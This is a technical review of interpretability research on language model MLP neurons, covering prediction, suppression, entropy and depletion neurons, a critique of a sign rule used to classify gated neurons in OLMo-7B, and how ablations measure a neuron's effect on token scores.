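| Detokenization | combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | deleting the first layer ruins predictions, and early attention focuses on nearby tokens |
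| Feature engineering | builds up information about the text | intermediate predictions barely improve, while other studies find more and more features in the stream |
| Prediction ensembling | turns this information into candidates for the next token | intermediate predictions approach the final one from about the middle of the model |
| Residual sharpening | removes features that are no longer useful and adjusts confidence | the last layers have the largest MLP outputs and the most suppression neurons |

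Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia, and measured how much the predictions changed on a million tokens of text. After most of these changes, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions after that swap.

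For the later stages, Lad and colleagues relied more on observation. They applied the logit lens after every layer and measured how far each intermediate prediction was from the final one. They also measured the size of each layer's output and how much attention went to the previous five tokens. They call their evidence for the stages tentative and warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can happen at once, and that particular kinds of token may progress differently.

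The weight survey appears at first to fit this scheme well. Conditional enrichment is most common in layers 7 to 11 of Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% to 43% of the way through the model, where one would expect feature engineering. A neuron that detects "Thailand" and adds "Buddhist" would be an example. Depletion neurons in the last layers could then remove whatever isn't needed to predict the next token.

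The biggest problem is that Lad and colleagues studied only ungated models. If building features required neurons that write along their input directions, these models should have many such neurons in the same layers. But the frequently firing neurons in GPT-2's first quarter write against their input directions, as do most neurons in the ungated models Oh and colleagues studied. If ungated models also have a feature-building stage, they seem to build features mostly with neurons that write against their input directions. So the stage alone can't explain why gated models use enrichment in those layers.

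Some of the depths don't match the stages either. In Yi-6B, 68% of conditional enrichment neurons are in the first layer, which belongs to detokenization. Conditional depletion in OLMo-1B peaks just after the middle, where the model should be starting to form predictions, so those neurons are probably not removing leftovers before the output. Overlap between the stages could explain these mismatches, but it would also make almost any distribution of neurons fit.

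Even a perfect match in depth wouldn't establish what the neurons do. Many properties change between early and late layers, including the locality of attention and the size of the MLP outputs. Any class of neuron that is common in the early-middle layers will coincide with feature engineering, whether or not it contributes to it. Deleting a whole layer can't isolate the effect of one class, because it removes the layer's attention heads and all its neurons together.

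The name "residual sharpening" can also be misleading, because in some Pythia models the intermediate predictions became less certain in the final layers. This suggests that these layers sometimes correct overconfidence, so a late depletion neuron might reduce support for the leading candidate even though that candidate is still useful for the prediction.

Depletion in the middle of a model could be part of building features, rather than mainly a way of cleaning up. Oh and colleagues found that most neurons in their ungated models act through the neurons of later layers, and that only a few, mostly in the last layers, clearly affect the logits. A weakening neuron, which writes partly against its input direction, can use the rest of its output vector to pass on something new, as the "weather" detector does when it replaces "weather" with "patterns".

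Gerstner and Schütze present their explanation as a hypothesis and planned to test it with ablations. For the early layers, this would mean switching off only the conditional enrichment neurons and comparing the result with switching off equally active neurons of other classes in the same layers. If the conditional enrichment neurons build up information about subjects such as "Thailand", switching them off should reduce the model's recall of facts about those subjects more than switching off the other neurons.

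## What are the prediction and suppression neurons of the final layers?

Enrichment and depletion describe how what a neuron writes relates to what it reads, but some late neurons are recognisable from what they write alone. They change the scores of one recognisable group of tokens and hardly affect the rest of the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues, who described them in ungated models in 2024, call them prediction neurons if they raise those scores and suppression neurons if they lower them. A third kind, the partition neuron, raises the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the other.

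### The shape of a neuron's effects

The method starts with the cosine $c_t$ between a neuron's output vector and the unembedding vector of each token $t$. For GPT-2 this gives about 50,000 numbers per neuron. One can then sort neurons without looking at the tokens at all, from three statistics of these numbers:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t (c_t-\mu)^2, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{c_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{c_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

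Here $V$ is the number of tokens and $\mu$ is the mean. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how widely the effects spread. Skew is positive if the extreme values are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. Kurtosis is large if a few extreme values, whether high or low, account for most of the spread. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

Take a vocabulary of 100 tokens, and an ordinary neuron whose effects are 0 on 40 tokens, ±1 on 48 and ±2 on 12, in arbitrary units. Changing a few of these values produces the other roles:

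| Neuron | Effects on the 100 tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | between −2 and 2 | 0.96 | 0 | 2.6 |
| prediction | the same, but two of the zeros become 10 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 21.9 |
| suppression | the same, but two of the zeros become −10 | 2.9 | −3.7 | 21.9 |
| partition | 2 or 4 on one half, −2 or −4 on the other | 10 | 0 | 1.4 |

In the second row, two tokens supply 99% of the sum that defines kurtosis. Prediction and suppression neurons therefore both have high kurtosis, but they differ in skew. A partition neuron has no outliers, so it can be identified only by its variance.

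Skew can miss a neuron that promotes some tokens and suppresses others. If one of the zeros becomes 10 and another becomes −10, the kurtosis is 23.1 but the skew is 0. The "weather" neuron in OPT, which promotes "patterns" and suppresses "weather", may be an example. Skew and kurtosis also don't measure how strong a neuron's effects are, because multiplying every effect by 100 leaves both unchanged.

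### Years, parentheses and spaces

Gurnee and colleagues first found these roles among what they call universal neurons, which have a counterpart that fires on the same inputs in models trained from other random starting weights. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT2-medium met their threshold for universality. They wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measured how much of the variance in a neuron's effects each test explains. For the prediction neuron in the table, whether a token is one of the two outliers explains 67% of the variance.

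One prediction neuron in GPT2-medium raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and a suppression neuron lowers the scores of the same numbers. Another suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. Other affected groups of tokens include second-person pronouns and single digits.

Their example of a partition neuron makes tokens that begin with a space more likely and those that don't less likely. GPT-2 attaches a space to the word after it, so "on" with a leading space starts a new word, while "on" without one usually continues a word. The neuron therefore pushes the model towards ending the current word, whatever the next word may be.

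Almost all universal neurons in the later layers had one of these roles. Universal neurons are rare, so this doesn't mean that most late neurons do.

### How common they are at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues counted the neurons in each role by computing skew and kurtosis for every neuron in five GPT2-medium models that differ only in their random starting weights. Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the midpoint of the network, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. The pattern is nearly the same in all five models.

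GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which could have produced the pattern by accident, because a neuron that writes something about an input word would also seem to target that word as an output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results.

Lad and colleagues found the same order in GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, and used it as evidence for their last two stages of inference.

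Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP layers build predictions mainly by promoting tokens. Gurnee and colleagues make a narrower claim about late layers, which they say both promote and suppress tokens. These results conflict less than they might seem to, because Geva and colleagues looked at the ten largest contributions in each layer, averaged over the network, and that average would hardly show suppression concentrated in the last few layers.

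There is less evidence from newer models, but it suggests the same pattern. Avrahamy and colleagues tracked the median kurtosis of output vectors in OLMo-2-7B, a gated model, across 4 trillion tokens of training. The kurtosis started at the level of a normal distribution, rose sharply early in training, and by the end was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Training therefore produces these sharply targeted neurons in the later part of gated models too. However, kurtosis doesn't distinguish promoting tokens from suppressing them, so this result can't show whether suppression dominates in the final layers.

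*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counted prediction and suppression neurons in ordinary models and in looped ones, which run the same block of layers several times before producing an output. In most of the looped models, these neurons tend to be in the layers after the loop, which run only once. This suggests that where they appear depends on closeness to the output rather than on how much computation came before.

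Ouro, one of the looped models, has prediction and suppression neurons inside the repeated block. After each pass, its residual stream is already close to a prediction, and the first layers of the next pass have to turn it back into a form they can process. The neurons' roles can't change between passes because they are properties of the weights, which every pass shares.

### Suppression neurons fire when the suppressed token is coming

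Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. A neuron that lowers the scores of years, for example, fires more often before a year such as "1970", though one would expect it to fire where a year would be wrong.

The proposed explanation is that the neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and reduce the model's confidence to the right level. A model is well calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be correct about 80% of the time. Suppose the rest of the model gives years a combined probability of 90% in contexts where a year actually follows 80% of the time. A suppression neuron that lowers every year's score by 0.81 would bring the combined probability down to about 80%.

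When a year does come next, the correction raises the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome, from 0.11 to 0.22. In the other fifth of cases, it lowers the loss from 2.30 to 1.61. The loss falls by 0.04 on average, so the neuron helps overall, even though it suppresses the token that comes next four out of five times it fires.

Gurnee and colleagues also found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same group of tokens. They propose that these neurons work as an ensemble: each makes a rough estimate of whether a year comes next, and the sum is more accurate than any single estimate. The gain depends on how independent the errors are. Averaging four estimates halves the error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 21% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

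An ensemble of ungated neurons would need both prediction and suppression neurons, because an ungated neuron that raises the predictions of year tokens can hardly lower them when the total is too high.

Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure whether the errors are independent. They did check whether neurons that fire on the same inputs are copies, and found very few with nearly identical weights. This is consistent with an ensemble, but also with such neurons sharing one common function while each has other, rarer ones.

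The correlation between firing and the suppressed tokens is weaker evidence for calibration than it looks, because a suppression neuron has little effect when its tokens are already unlikely. If years have a probability of 0.1%, lowering their scores by 0.81 reduces that probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so training puts little pressure on the neuron to fire there. Almost any useful suppression neuron will therefore fire mainly where its tokens are likely, whatever its function.

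Several other things could produce the same correlation. The neuron may respond to text full of years, such as a bibliography, without estimating anything about the next token. It may also help the model choose among years. If it lowers all years by 1 while a prediction neuron raises "1970" by 1, every year except 1970 ends up lower. Or it may correct for overshooting by earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues connect suppression neurons with reports that late MLP layers push down the leading candidate, and that this helps a model recover when one of its components fails.

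Only the calibration reading implies that, among positions where the rest of the model gives years the same probability, the neuron should fire more strongly where years actually follow less often. Gurnee and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they studied these neurons using weights and activations, without interventions.

### Entropy neurons

A model can also change its confidence without favouring or disfavouring any token. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium that has the fifteenth-largest weights in the model but the smallest variance in its effects on the logits. This is odd, because a neuron in the last layer has no later layers to influence, and weight decay penalises large weights that do nothing.

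The neuron acts through the final normalisation. The logit of a token is $u_t \cdot x_{\text{final}} / s$, where $s$ grows with the size of the whole stream. If the neuron adds a large vector perpendicular to every $u_t$, the numerators stay the same while $s$ increases, so all logits shrink towards zero by the same factor.

The earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If $s$ doubles, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The ranking is the same, but the distribution is flatter. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.83 to 1.02. A perpendicular vector has to be 1.7 times as long as the rest of the stream to double $s$, so the neuron needs large weights.

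Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at a series of values and comparing its effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As its activation increased, $s$ and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. A neuron in the layer before, whose output vector points almost the opposite way (a cosine of −0.886), had the opposite effect, presumably by cancelling something already in the stream. The experiment shows what these neurons can do, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the model uses them this way on ordinary text.

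In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text, once letting $s$ change in response and once holding it fixed. Holding $s$ fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons and removed most of the effect for some of them.

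Entropy neurons in GPT-2 small write almost entirely to about a dozen directions in the stream that have almost no direct effect on the token scores. This is surprising because the stream has only 768 dimensions, from which the unembedding has to produce 50,257 scores. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, may encourage this. In a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout, such directions have less direct effect on the scores than in an otherwise identical version trained without it.

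Entropy neurons also occur in gated models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. The normalisation accounts for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where much of their effect must come through the logits.

On real text, one entropy neuron in GPT-2 small behaves much as suppression neurons should if the calibration reading is right. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right but rose steeply where it had been confident and wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron keeps the loss from spiking.

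The same neuron is especially active on repeated text, where models become very sure of what comes next. When Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100 tokens twice and limited the neuron during the second pass, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% for phrases that repeat naturally. Disabling the attention head that contributes most to continuing repeated text roughly halved the neuron's activation, so the neuron responds to the repetition.

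Entropy neurons seem to benefit the model as a whole only slightly. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the normalisation in GPT-2 with a fixed scale, one layer at a time, while training the model a little further. This disables entropy neurons, because their output can no longer change $s$. The loss of the largest resulting model was only about 0.03 higher, though longer training didn't close the gap. That model seemed highly overconfident on a few sequences from a broader collection of text. The collection included tokens, such as control characters, that were missing from the further training data.

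Training a base model further to make it an assistant changes how confident it is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons are responsible. From the last layer of each model, it took the quarter of neurons with the largest weights and picked the ten with the most even effect on the logits. Base models and their further-trained versions largely shared the same ten, with similar values, and the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But it compared only weights, and the same neurons could still fire more or less often after the extra training, which would also change the model's confidence.

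Stolfo and colleagues describe one more kind, the token frequency neuron, which changes each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Like a partition neuron, it affects most of the vocabulary, but its effect is graded. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move towards the frequencies of tokens in text, and these neurons push the predictions towards or away from those frequencies.

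Output weights alone can mislead about a neuron's effect. One of these neurons, in Pythia-410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, but ablation showed that it moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, rather than further away as its weights suggest. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron corrects for this.

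### One neuron with several roles

Searching for high kurtosis finds neurons with a single purpose but tends to miss those with several. Suppose that, in the vocabulary of 100 tokens, a neuron adds 10 to the scores of ten tokens instead of two, because it promotes five concepts with two tokens each. It promotes each token as strongly as before, but its kurtosis drops from 21.9 to 6.7. Gurnee and colleagues included only neurons with kurtosis above 10 when they compared the skews of late neurons, so they would have excluded this one.

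Avrahamy and colleagues rely on the same fact in ROTATE, their method for splitting weight vectors into components. If mixing concepts lowers kurtosis, then a direction near the neuron's vector with higher kurtosis may be one of the concepts in the mixture. To check this, they compared neurons that earlier work had identified as holding a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

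For a weight vector $w$, the method looks for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1+\text{kurtosis}(v)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where the kurtosis is that of the scores $v \cdot u_t$, minus 3 so that a bell curve counts as zero. The first term rewards a sharp effect on a few tokens, the second keeps $v$ close to the neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After finding one component, the method hides the tokens that dominate it and starts again, 50 times in all. It also has to exclude "glitch tokens", which hardly occurred in training and have vectors of extreme length. Otherwise the search keeps running into them.

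A search for sharp directions may find some even if the neuron doesn't use them. The components do bring up tokens that the neuron's own list doesn't show. In a sample of gate vectors from Gemma-2-2B, 97.1% of the components' top tokens were outside the top 200 for the whole vector. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, near the middle of the list, so the whole vector responds to a typical one of them about as much as to a random token.

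We therefore need tests of behaviour to tell whether the components matter. Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write sentences that matched a component's description and others that didn't. A component passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. Depending on the model and layer, 46 to 71% of components passed, compared with 17 to 25% for a random baseline and 33 to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders. So the method finds a lot of real structure, but many components fail the test. Different random starts also led to much the same components, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matching ones.

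ROTATE can't find entropy neurons, as Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge, because it searches only for directions that line up with tokens.

The main example is a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B with two unrelated uses. Its activation is positive on code and formulas about plus and minus signs (2.76 in one case) and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817" (−4.53). One component of its output vector has a skew of 4.6, with "negative" and "positive" at the top. The neuron promotes these words when its activation is positive. Another component has a skew of −4.1, with "wasn't" and "didn't" at the bottom.

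The neuron's activation is negative on the phrases about time, so it promotes "wasn't" and "until" there, even though the second component would be classed as suppressing "wasn't" under the rule for ungated models.

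## Are depletion neurons the same as suppression neurons?

In OLMo-7B, depletion neurons are almost never suppression neurons. Gerstner and Schütze found 13,330 depletion neurons in this model, counting both conditional and unconditional ones, and 410 suppression neurons. Only one neuron is in both groups. By contrast, 274 depletion neurons count as prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a few tokens.

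Depletion and suppression are different properties, although both names sound like making something smaller. Depletion compares what a neuron writes with what it reads, while suppression depends only on which scores the neuron lowers. (According to Oh and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Gerstner and co-workers uses the terms "strengthening" and "weakening" neurons instead.) The significance of the missing overlap depends on how Gerstner and Schütze assigned the labels, and their test for suppression involves a guess about how each neuron behaves on text.

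### Adapting the roles to gated neurons

Gurnee and colleagues defined prediction and suppression neurons for ungated models, using the kurtosis and skew of a neuron's effects on the vocabulary. Gerstner and Schütze changed this definition in two ways.

The first change is to the test for whether a neuron's effect is sharp enough to count. They used kurtosis alone because it was highly correlated with absolute skew in OLMo-7B. They took the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance as partition neurons, then set the kurtosis cutoff so that none of them passed it. The resulting cutoff was an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of about 231.

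That is a very high bar. If a neuron raises a fraction $p$ of the vocabulary equally and leaves all other tokens alone, its excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6$$

In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this value is 245 for 200 tokens and 138 for 350. A neuron that raised 350 year tokens equally would therefore miss the cutoff, even if it did nothing else. The cutoff admits 1,729 neurons, about half a percent of the model's neurons.

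The second change concerns the sign. In a gated neuron, skew alone can't separate prediction from suppression, so Gerstner and Schütze use the sign of a product instead:

$$\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{gate}}) \cdot \text{skew}$$

A positive product means prediction and a negative one means suppression. The cosine is a proxy for the usual sign of the neuron's activation. If the two reading vectors are similar, their readings should mostly have the same sign, which makes the activation positive. Gerstner and Schütze call this "not very trustworthy".

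### The counts

The table shows how many neurons of each class have each role, with the share of the class in brackets.

| Class | Neurons | Prediction | Suppression | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional depletion, typical | 243 | 73 (30%) | 0 | 51 (21%) |
| Unconditional depletion, atypical | 604 | 114 (19%) | 0 | 61 (10%) |
| Conditional depletion, typical | 12,439 | 68 (0.55%) | 1 (0.01%) | 24 (0.19%) |
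| Conditional depletion, atypical | 44 | 19 (43%) | 0 | 13 (30%) |
| Proportional change, typical | 23,814 | 111 (0.47%) | 206 (0.87%) | 139 (0.58%) |
| Proportional change, atypical | 128 | 25 (20%) | 0 | 16 (13%) |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 826 (0.43%) | 203 (0.11%) | 516 (0.27%) |
| Conditional enrichment, typical | 121,673 | 48 (0.04%) | 0 | 179 (0.15%) |
| Conditional enrichment, atypical | 674 | 14 (2.1%) | 0 | 0 |
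| Unconditional enrichment, typical | 24 | 6 (25%) | 0 | 0 |
| Unconditional enrichment, atypical | 236 | 15 (6.4%) | 0 | 1 (0.4%) |
| All | 352,256 | 1,319 (0.37%) | 410 (0.12%) | 1,000 (0.28%) |

Unconditional depletion neurons are 80 times as likely to be prediction neurons as the average neuron in the model. None of the 243 are suppression neurons, but this alone is weak evidence, because suppression neurons are so rare that one would expect only 0.3 of them in a group that size. The absence is more informative among the 73 that pass the kurtosis cutoff. Suppression neurons make up 24% of all neurons that pass it, so one would expect about 17 among the 73.

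The prediction rate is also high among typical unconditional enrichment neurons, at 25%, though that is only six prediction neurons. Seven rows of the table cover neurons with at least two of their three cosines above 0.5 in absolute value. Of the 1,953 neurons in those rows, 266 (14%) are prediction neurons and none are suppression neurons. In the other four rows, the prediction rate is 0.3%. So a neuron whose weight vectors lie near a common line is much more likely to have a sharp effect on a few tokens, whether it strengthens or weakens what it reads.

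About 97% of depletion neurons have none of the roles, including suppression. Most prediction neurons are orthogonal output neurons.

### Depletion neurons that push tokens back up

Gerstner and Schütze report these counts but don't work out what their sign rule implies for depletion neurons. The implication follows from the angles between the vectors.

For a typical unconditional depletion neuron, we can make the gate–input cosine positive by reversing both the input and output vectors if necessary. The gate and input vectors are then less than 60 degrees apart, and the input and output vectors are more than 120 degrees apart, so the gate and output vectors must be more than 60 degrees apart. This class also requires the gate–output cosine to be above 0.5 in absolute value, so that angle must exceed 120 degrees. Both reading vectors therefore point against the output vector.

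If such a neuron counts as a prediction neuron, its output vector points towards a few tokens. Its gate opens when the residual stream points roughly the other way, meaning that something has pushed those tokens down. If the input reading is positive, the neuron pushes them back up.

A suppression neuron in this class would instead have a gate that opens when the tokens are already favoured, and it would make them less so. Most people would probably imagine a depletion neuron this way, but the table contains none of this kind and 73 of the restoring kind.

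Part of this result depends only on the weights. Flipping a neuron's gate vector changes what the neuron does, so the gate vector's direction has a definite meaning, and in all 73 neurons it points against the token side of the output vector. The claim that the neuron usually raises those tokens once the gate is open depends on the guess about activations.

A gate that points against a neuron's output vector could still respond positively to one of the tokens the vector points towards, because the vector can point towards several tokens while having only a modest cosine with each. For the "again" neuron, 31.9634, the token lists show that both reading vectors point away from "again". The paper gives only the counts for the other 72 neurons.

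By the same argument, typical unconditional enrichment neurons have the opposite gate. The six that count as prediction neurons, including the "review" neuron, have gates that open when their tokens are already favoured, and the neurons then promote those tokens further.

### Testing the sign rule on text

The "again" neuron is one of the 73, so by the rule it should mostly raise "again". On text, it lowers the word more often than it raises it, and it also lowers it at its strongest activation, so this "prediction" neuron acts more like a suppression neuron. Gerstner and Schütze say in their GLUScope paper that this is contrary to what they predicted from the weights.

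To see how the rule can fail even when the reading vectors are similar, let both have length 1 and let $c$ be their cosine. Write $a$ for the stream's component along the direction halfway between them, and $b$ for its component along the direction in which they differ. The product of the gate and input readings is then exactly

$$g\,h = \frac{1+c}{2}\,a^2 - \frac{1-c}{2}\,b^2$$

Swish keeps the sign of the gate reading, so the activation has the same sign as this product. The activation is negative when $b^2$ is more than $(1+c)/(1-c)$ times $a^2$. For the "again" neuron, with a cosine of 0.72, that factor is about 6, so $b$ has to be about 2.5 times as large as $a$. This is evidently usual for this neuron, although it would be uncommon if the stream pointed in random directions.

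The rule therefore works only if the stream is about equally spread over the directions a neuron reads. The factor of 6 allows for some unevenness. The factor falls to 3 at a cosine of 0.5 and to 1.06 at 0.03, where even slight unevenness can reverse the sign.

Among the other five case-study neurons, the "review", "well", "these" and "when" neurons should count as prediction neurons, judging by their cosines and token lists. As expected, each neuron's strongest activations raise its word by a wide margin.

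The "there" neuron fails the test. Its strongest activation also promotes "there" by a wide margin, but the rule labels it a suppression neuron because its gate–input cosine is −0.03.

So the label matches the stronger side for four of the six neurons. We can't estimate an error rate from six hand-picked neurons, and a peak isn't the same as typical behaviour. But the two exceptions matter here because one is the only neuron among the 73 whose behaviour on text the paper reports, and the other is the only suppression neuron among the case studies.

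The guess is also avoidable for OLMo-7B, because the dataset behind GLUScope records how often each sign combination occurs for every neuron, along with the average activation in each case. One could use those numbers to decide which side of each neuron matters most, and then redo the table.

### Where the suppression neurons are

All but one of the 410 suppression neurons are proportional change or orthogonal output neurons. The rule is least reliable for these two types because their gate–input cosines are often close to zero.

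Among orthogonal output neurons, 826 are labeled prediction and 203 suppression. Among typical proportional change neurons, 111 are labeled prediction and 206 suppression. Random signs would almost never produce such uneven splits, so training has left some regularity in how the reading vectors relate to the output vector. But this regularity is not enough to infer which way a neuron fires from the sign of a tiny cosine.

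The skew may be unreliable too. Gerstner and Schütze selected neurons by kurtosis alone, so a neuron that strongly raises one token and strongly lowers another can pass the cutoff with a skew near zero. Neither label would describe such a neuron. Gerstner and Schütze found that high kurtosis usually comes with high skew, so these neurons are probably rare.

Some of these neurons may still deplete tokens in the everyday sense. A neuron that detects a token mainly with its gate and then lowers that token's prediction is classified as a proportional change neuron. Neuron 31.8342 looks like an example. Its gate and output vectors both correspond to suffixes like "-ot", while its input vector points away from related word pieces. Based on these weights, Gerstner and Schütze expect the neuron to lower the predictions of these suffixes when they are present.

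The cutoff excludes other neurons, such as 31.10424. Its gate and output vectors have "score" among their top tokens, and its input vector has "score" at the opposite end. If the residual stream points towards "score", the gate reading is positive, the input reading is negative, and the neuron makes "score" less likely. This would be both depletion and suppression, but the neuron's cosines are too small, so it counts as orthogonal output. (In practice it activates on "Paris", and Gerstner and Schütze say they have no idea why.) The "YouTube" neuron is a similar case.

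So the empty suppression column shows only that no OLMo-7B neuron with a very sharp output detects a token and lowers it with all three vectors strongly aligned. The 206 suppression neurons in the proportional change class could still include many that lower the tokens their gates detect. They could also include many whose gates open when a token is already unlikely and which push it down further. The published counts don't distinguish these two kinds because they leave out whether the gate points towards or away from the affected tokens.

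### Depletion without any target tokens

A depletion neuron can also weaken a direction that has little to do with particular tokens. The only two entropy neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in OLMo-7B are conditional depletion neurons in the last layer. If such a neuron shrinks a large component that barely affects any token's score, the final normalisation scales up the rest, which makes the model more confident. The neuron would then be depleting a direction without suppressing any particular token. Whether these two neurons do this depends on their activations on text.

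Other depletion neurons may act mainly on attention. Attention heads often attend almost entirely to the first token of a text, which leaves them with very little effect. In GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to make heads inactive in this way. When they removed a layer 4 neuron's contribution to the input of one head in the next layer, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

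Gerstner and Schütze looked for such neurons in OLMo-7B by comparing output vectors with the direction that makes a head attend to the first token. They found 21 neurons with an absolute cosine above 0.71, of which 17 are unconditional depletion neurons. Most of the 21 are also partition neurons. One depletion neuron in layer 30 seems to lower the scores of odd tokens or raise those of common English function words, depending on what is present. It also meets the cosine criterion for 15 heads in layer 31, so changing token scores may be only part of its function.

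Oh and colleagues give similar examples from an ungated model. Two of four neurons with strongly coupled input and output vectors write against their own input directions without changing next-token scores.

### How much depth can explain

Prediction, suppression and unconditional depletion neurons occur mostly in the final layers of OLMo-7B, as do partition neurons, though less consistently. Two kinds of neuron concentrated in the same layers will overlap more than their overall rates suggest, even if nothing else connects them. The published table pools all 32 layers, so it overstates the link between depletion and prediction.

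However, depth can't explain all of the association. The overlap expected by chance would be highest if all 1,319 prediction neurons and all 243 typical unconditional depletion neurons were in the same layer. Prediction neurons would then make up 12% of that layer's 11,008 neurons, so about 29 of the 243 depletion neurons would be prediction neurons by chance. The actual count is 73, so some of the association must exist within layers. The same calculation gives at most 22 partition neurons, and the actual count is 51.

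What remains could still reflect the alignment of the vectors more than depletion itself. A neuron specific to a single token tends to have reading and output vectors that all point either in that token's direction or opposite to it, which gives the neuron both a sharp effect on the vocabulary and large cosines. Comparing depletion and enrichment neurons from the same layer with equally large cosines would separate the two explanations, but the whole model has only 24 typical unconditional enrichment neurons, which is hardly enough for this comparison.

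Depth may matter more for conditional depletion neurons. The 12,483 neurons in this class would include about 47 prediction neurons and 14 suppression neurons at the model's overall rates, but they actually include 87 and 1. If suppression neurons appear as late in OLMo-7B as they do in GPT-2, they would rarely share a layer with conditional depletion neurons, which tend to come earlier.

All of these counts come from OLMo-7B. The OLMo models are atypical in having many conditional depletion neurons, which some of the other surveyed models largely lack. The kurtosis cutoff also depends on OLMo-7B's neurons, so the same procedure would give a different cutoff for prediction and suppression neurons in Llama or Gemma.

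## How can a neuron's effect on a token be measured, and what have interventions shown?

A neuron's weights indicate which token scores it could raise or lower, and recordings on text show when it fires. Measuring how much a prediction depends on the neuron requires changing its activation while the model runs. The same neuron can look important or irrelevant depending on what one compares.

### Direct and total effects

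Let $a$ be the neuron's activation in a context $x$, and let $a_0$ be the value that replaces it, for example zero. Measured against $a_0$, the direct effect on the logit of token $t$ is

$$D_t(x) = \frac{(a - a_0)\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t)}{s}$$

With $a_0 = 0$, this is the earlier $\delta_t$, and one ordinary run of the model is enough to compute it. The total effect takes a second run, in which $a_0$ replaces $a$ and everything after the neuron responds to the change:

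$$T_t(x) = z_t(x) - z_t(x;\, a \to a_0)$$

A negative value for either number means that the neuron lowers the token's score by that measure. The difference between the two numbers is the indirect effect, which comes from later layers and from the scale $s$ of the final normalisation. For a neuron in the first layer, the indirect effect can be much larger than the direct one and have the opposite sign. For a neuron in the last layer, the indirect effect can come only from the scale.

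The measured effect can also depend on which positions are ablated. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so ablating a neuron at every position can change a token's score at a position where the neuron was inactive.

Ablating every neuron separately is slow, so many studies use a gradient to estimate each neuron's total effect at once, multiplying $a - a_0$ by the slope of the logit at the current activation. This assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is often false. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) found substantial nonlinear effects that differ from neuron to neuron.

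### What an average leaves out

Either effect can be averaged over all text, or only over contexts of a stated kind $C$:

$$\bar{T}_t = \mathbb{E}_x\big[T_t(x)\big], \qquad \bar{T}_{t \mid C} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[T_t(x) \,\big|\, x \in C\big]$$

Suppose a neuron is active at 2% of positions and lowers the logit of "again" by 1.5 at each of them. Its average effect over all positions is 0.02 × (−1.5) = −0.03. A neuron that lowered the logit by 0.03 at every position would have the same average effect, but it would reduce the probability of "again" only from 0.30 to 0.294, whereas the first neuron reduces it from 0.30 to about 0.087 where it is active.

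These probabilities follow from the earlier rule for $\Delta \log p_t$ if the other logits stay the same. The same change in the logit lowers a probability of 0.001 to about 0.0002, which makes almost no difference to the prediction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is 0.18 in the first case and 0.0007 in the second.

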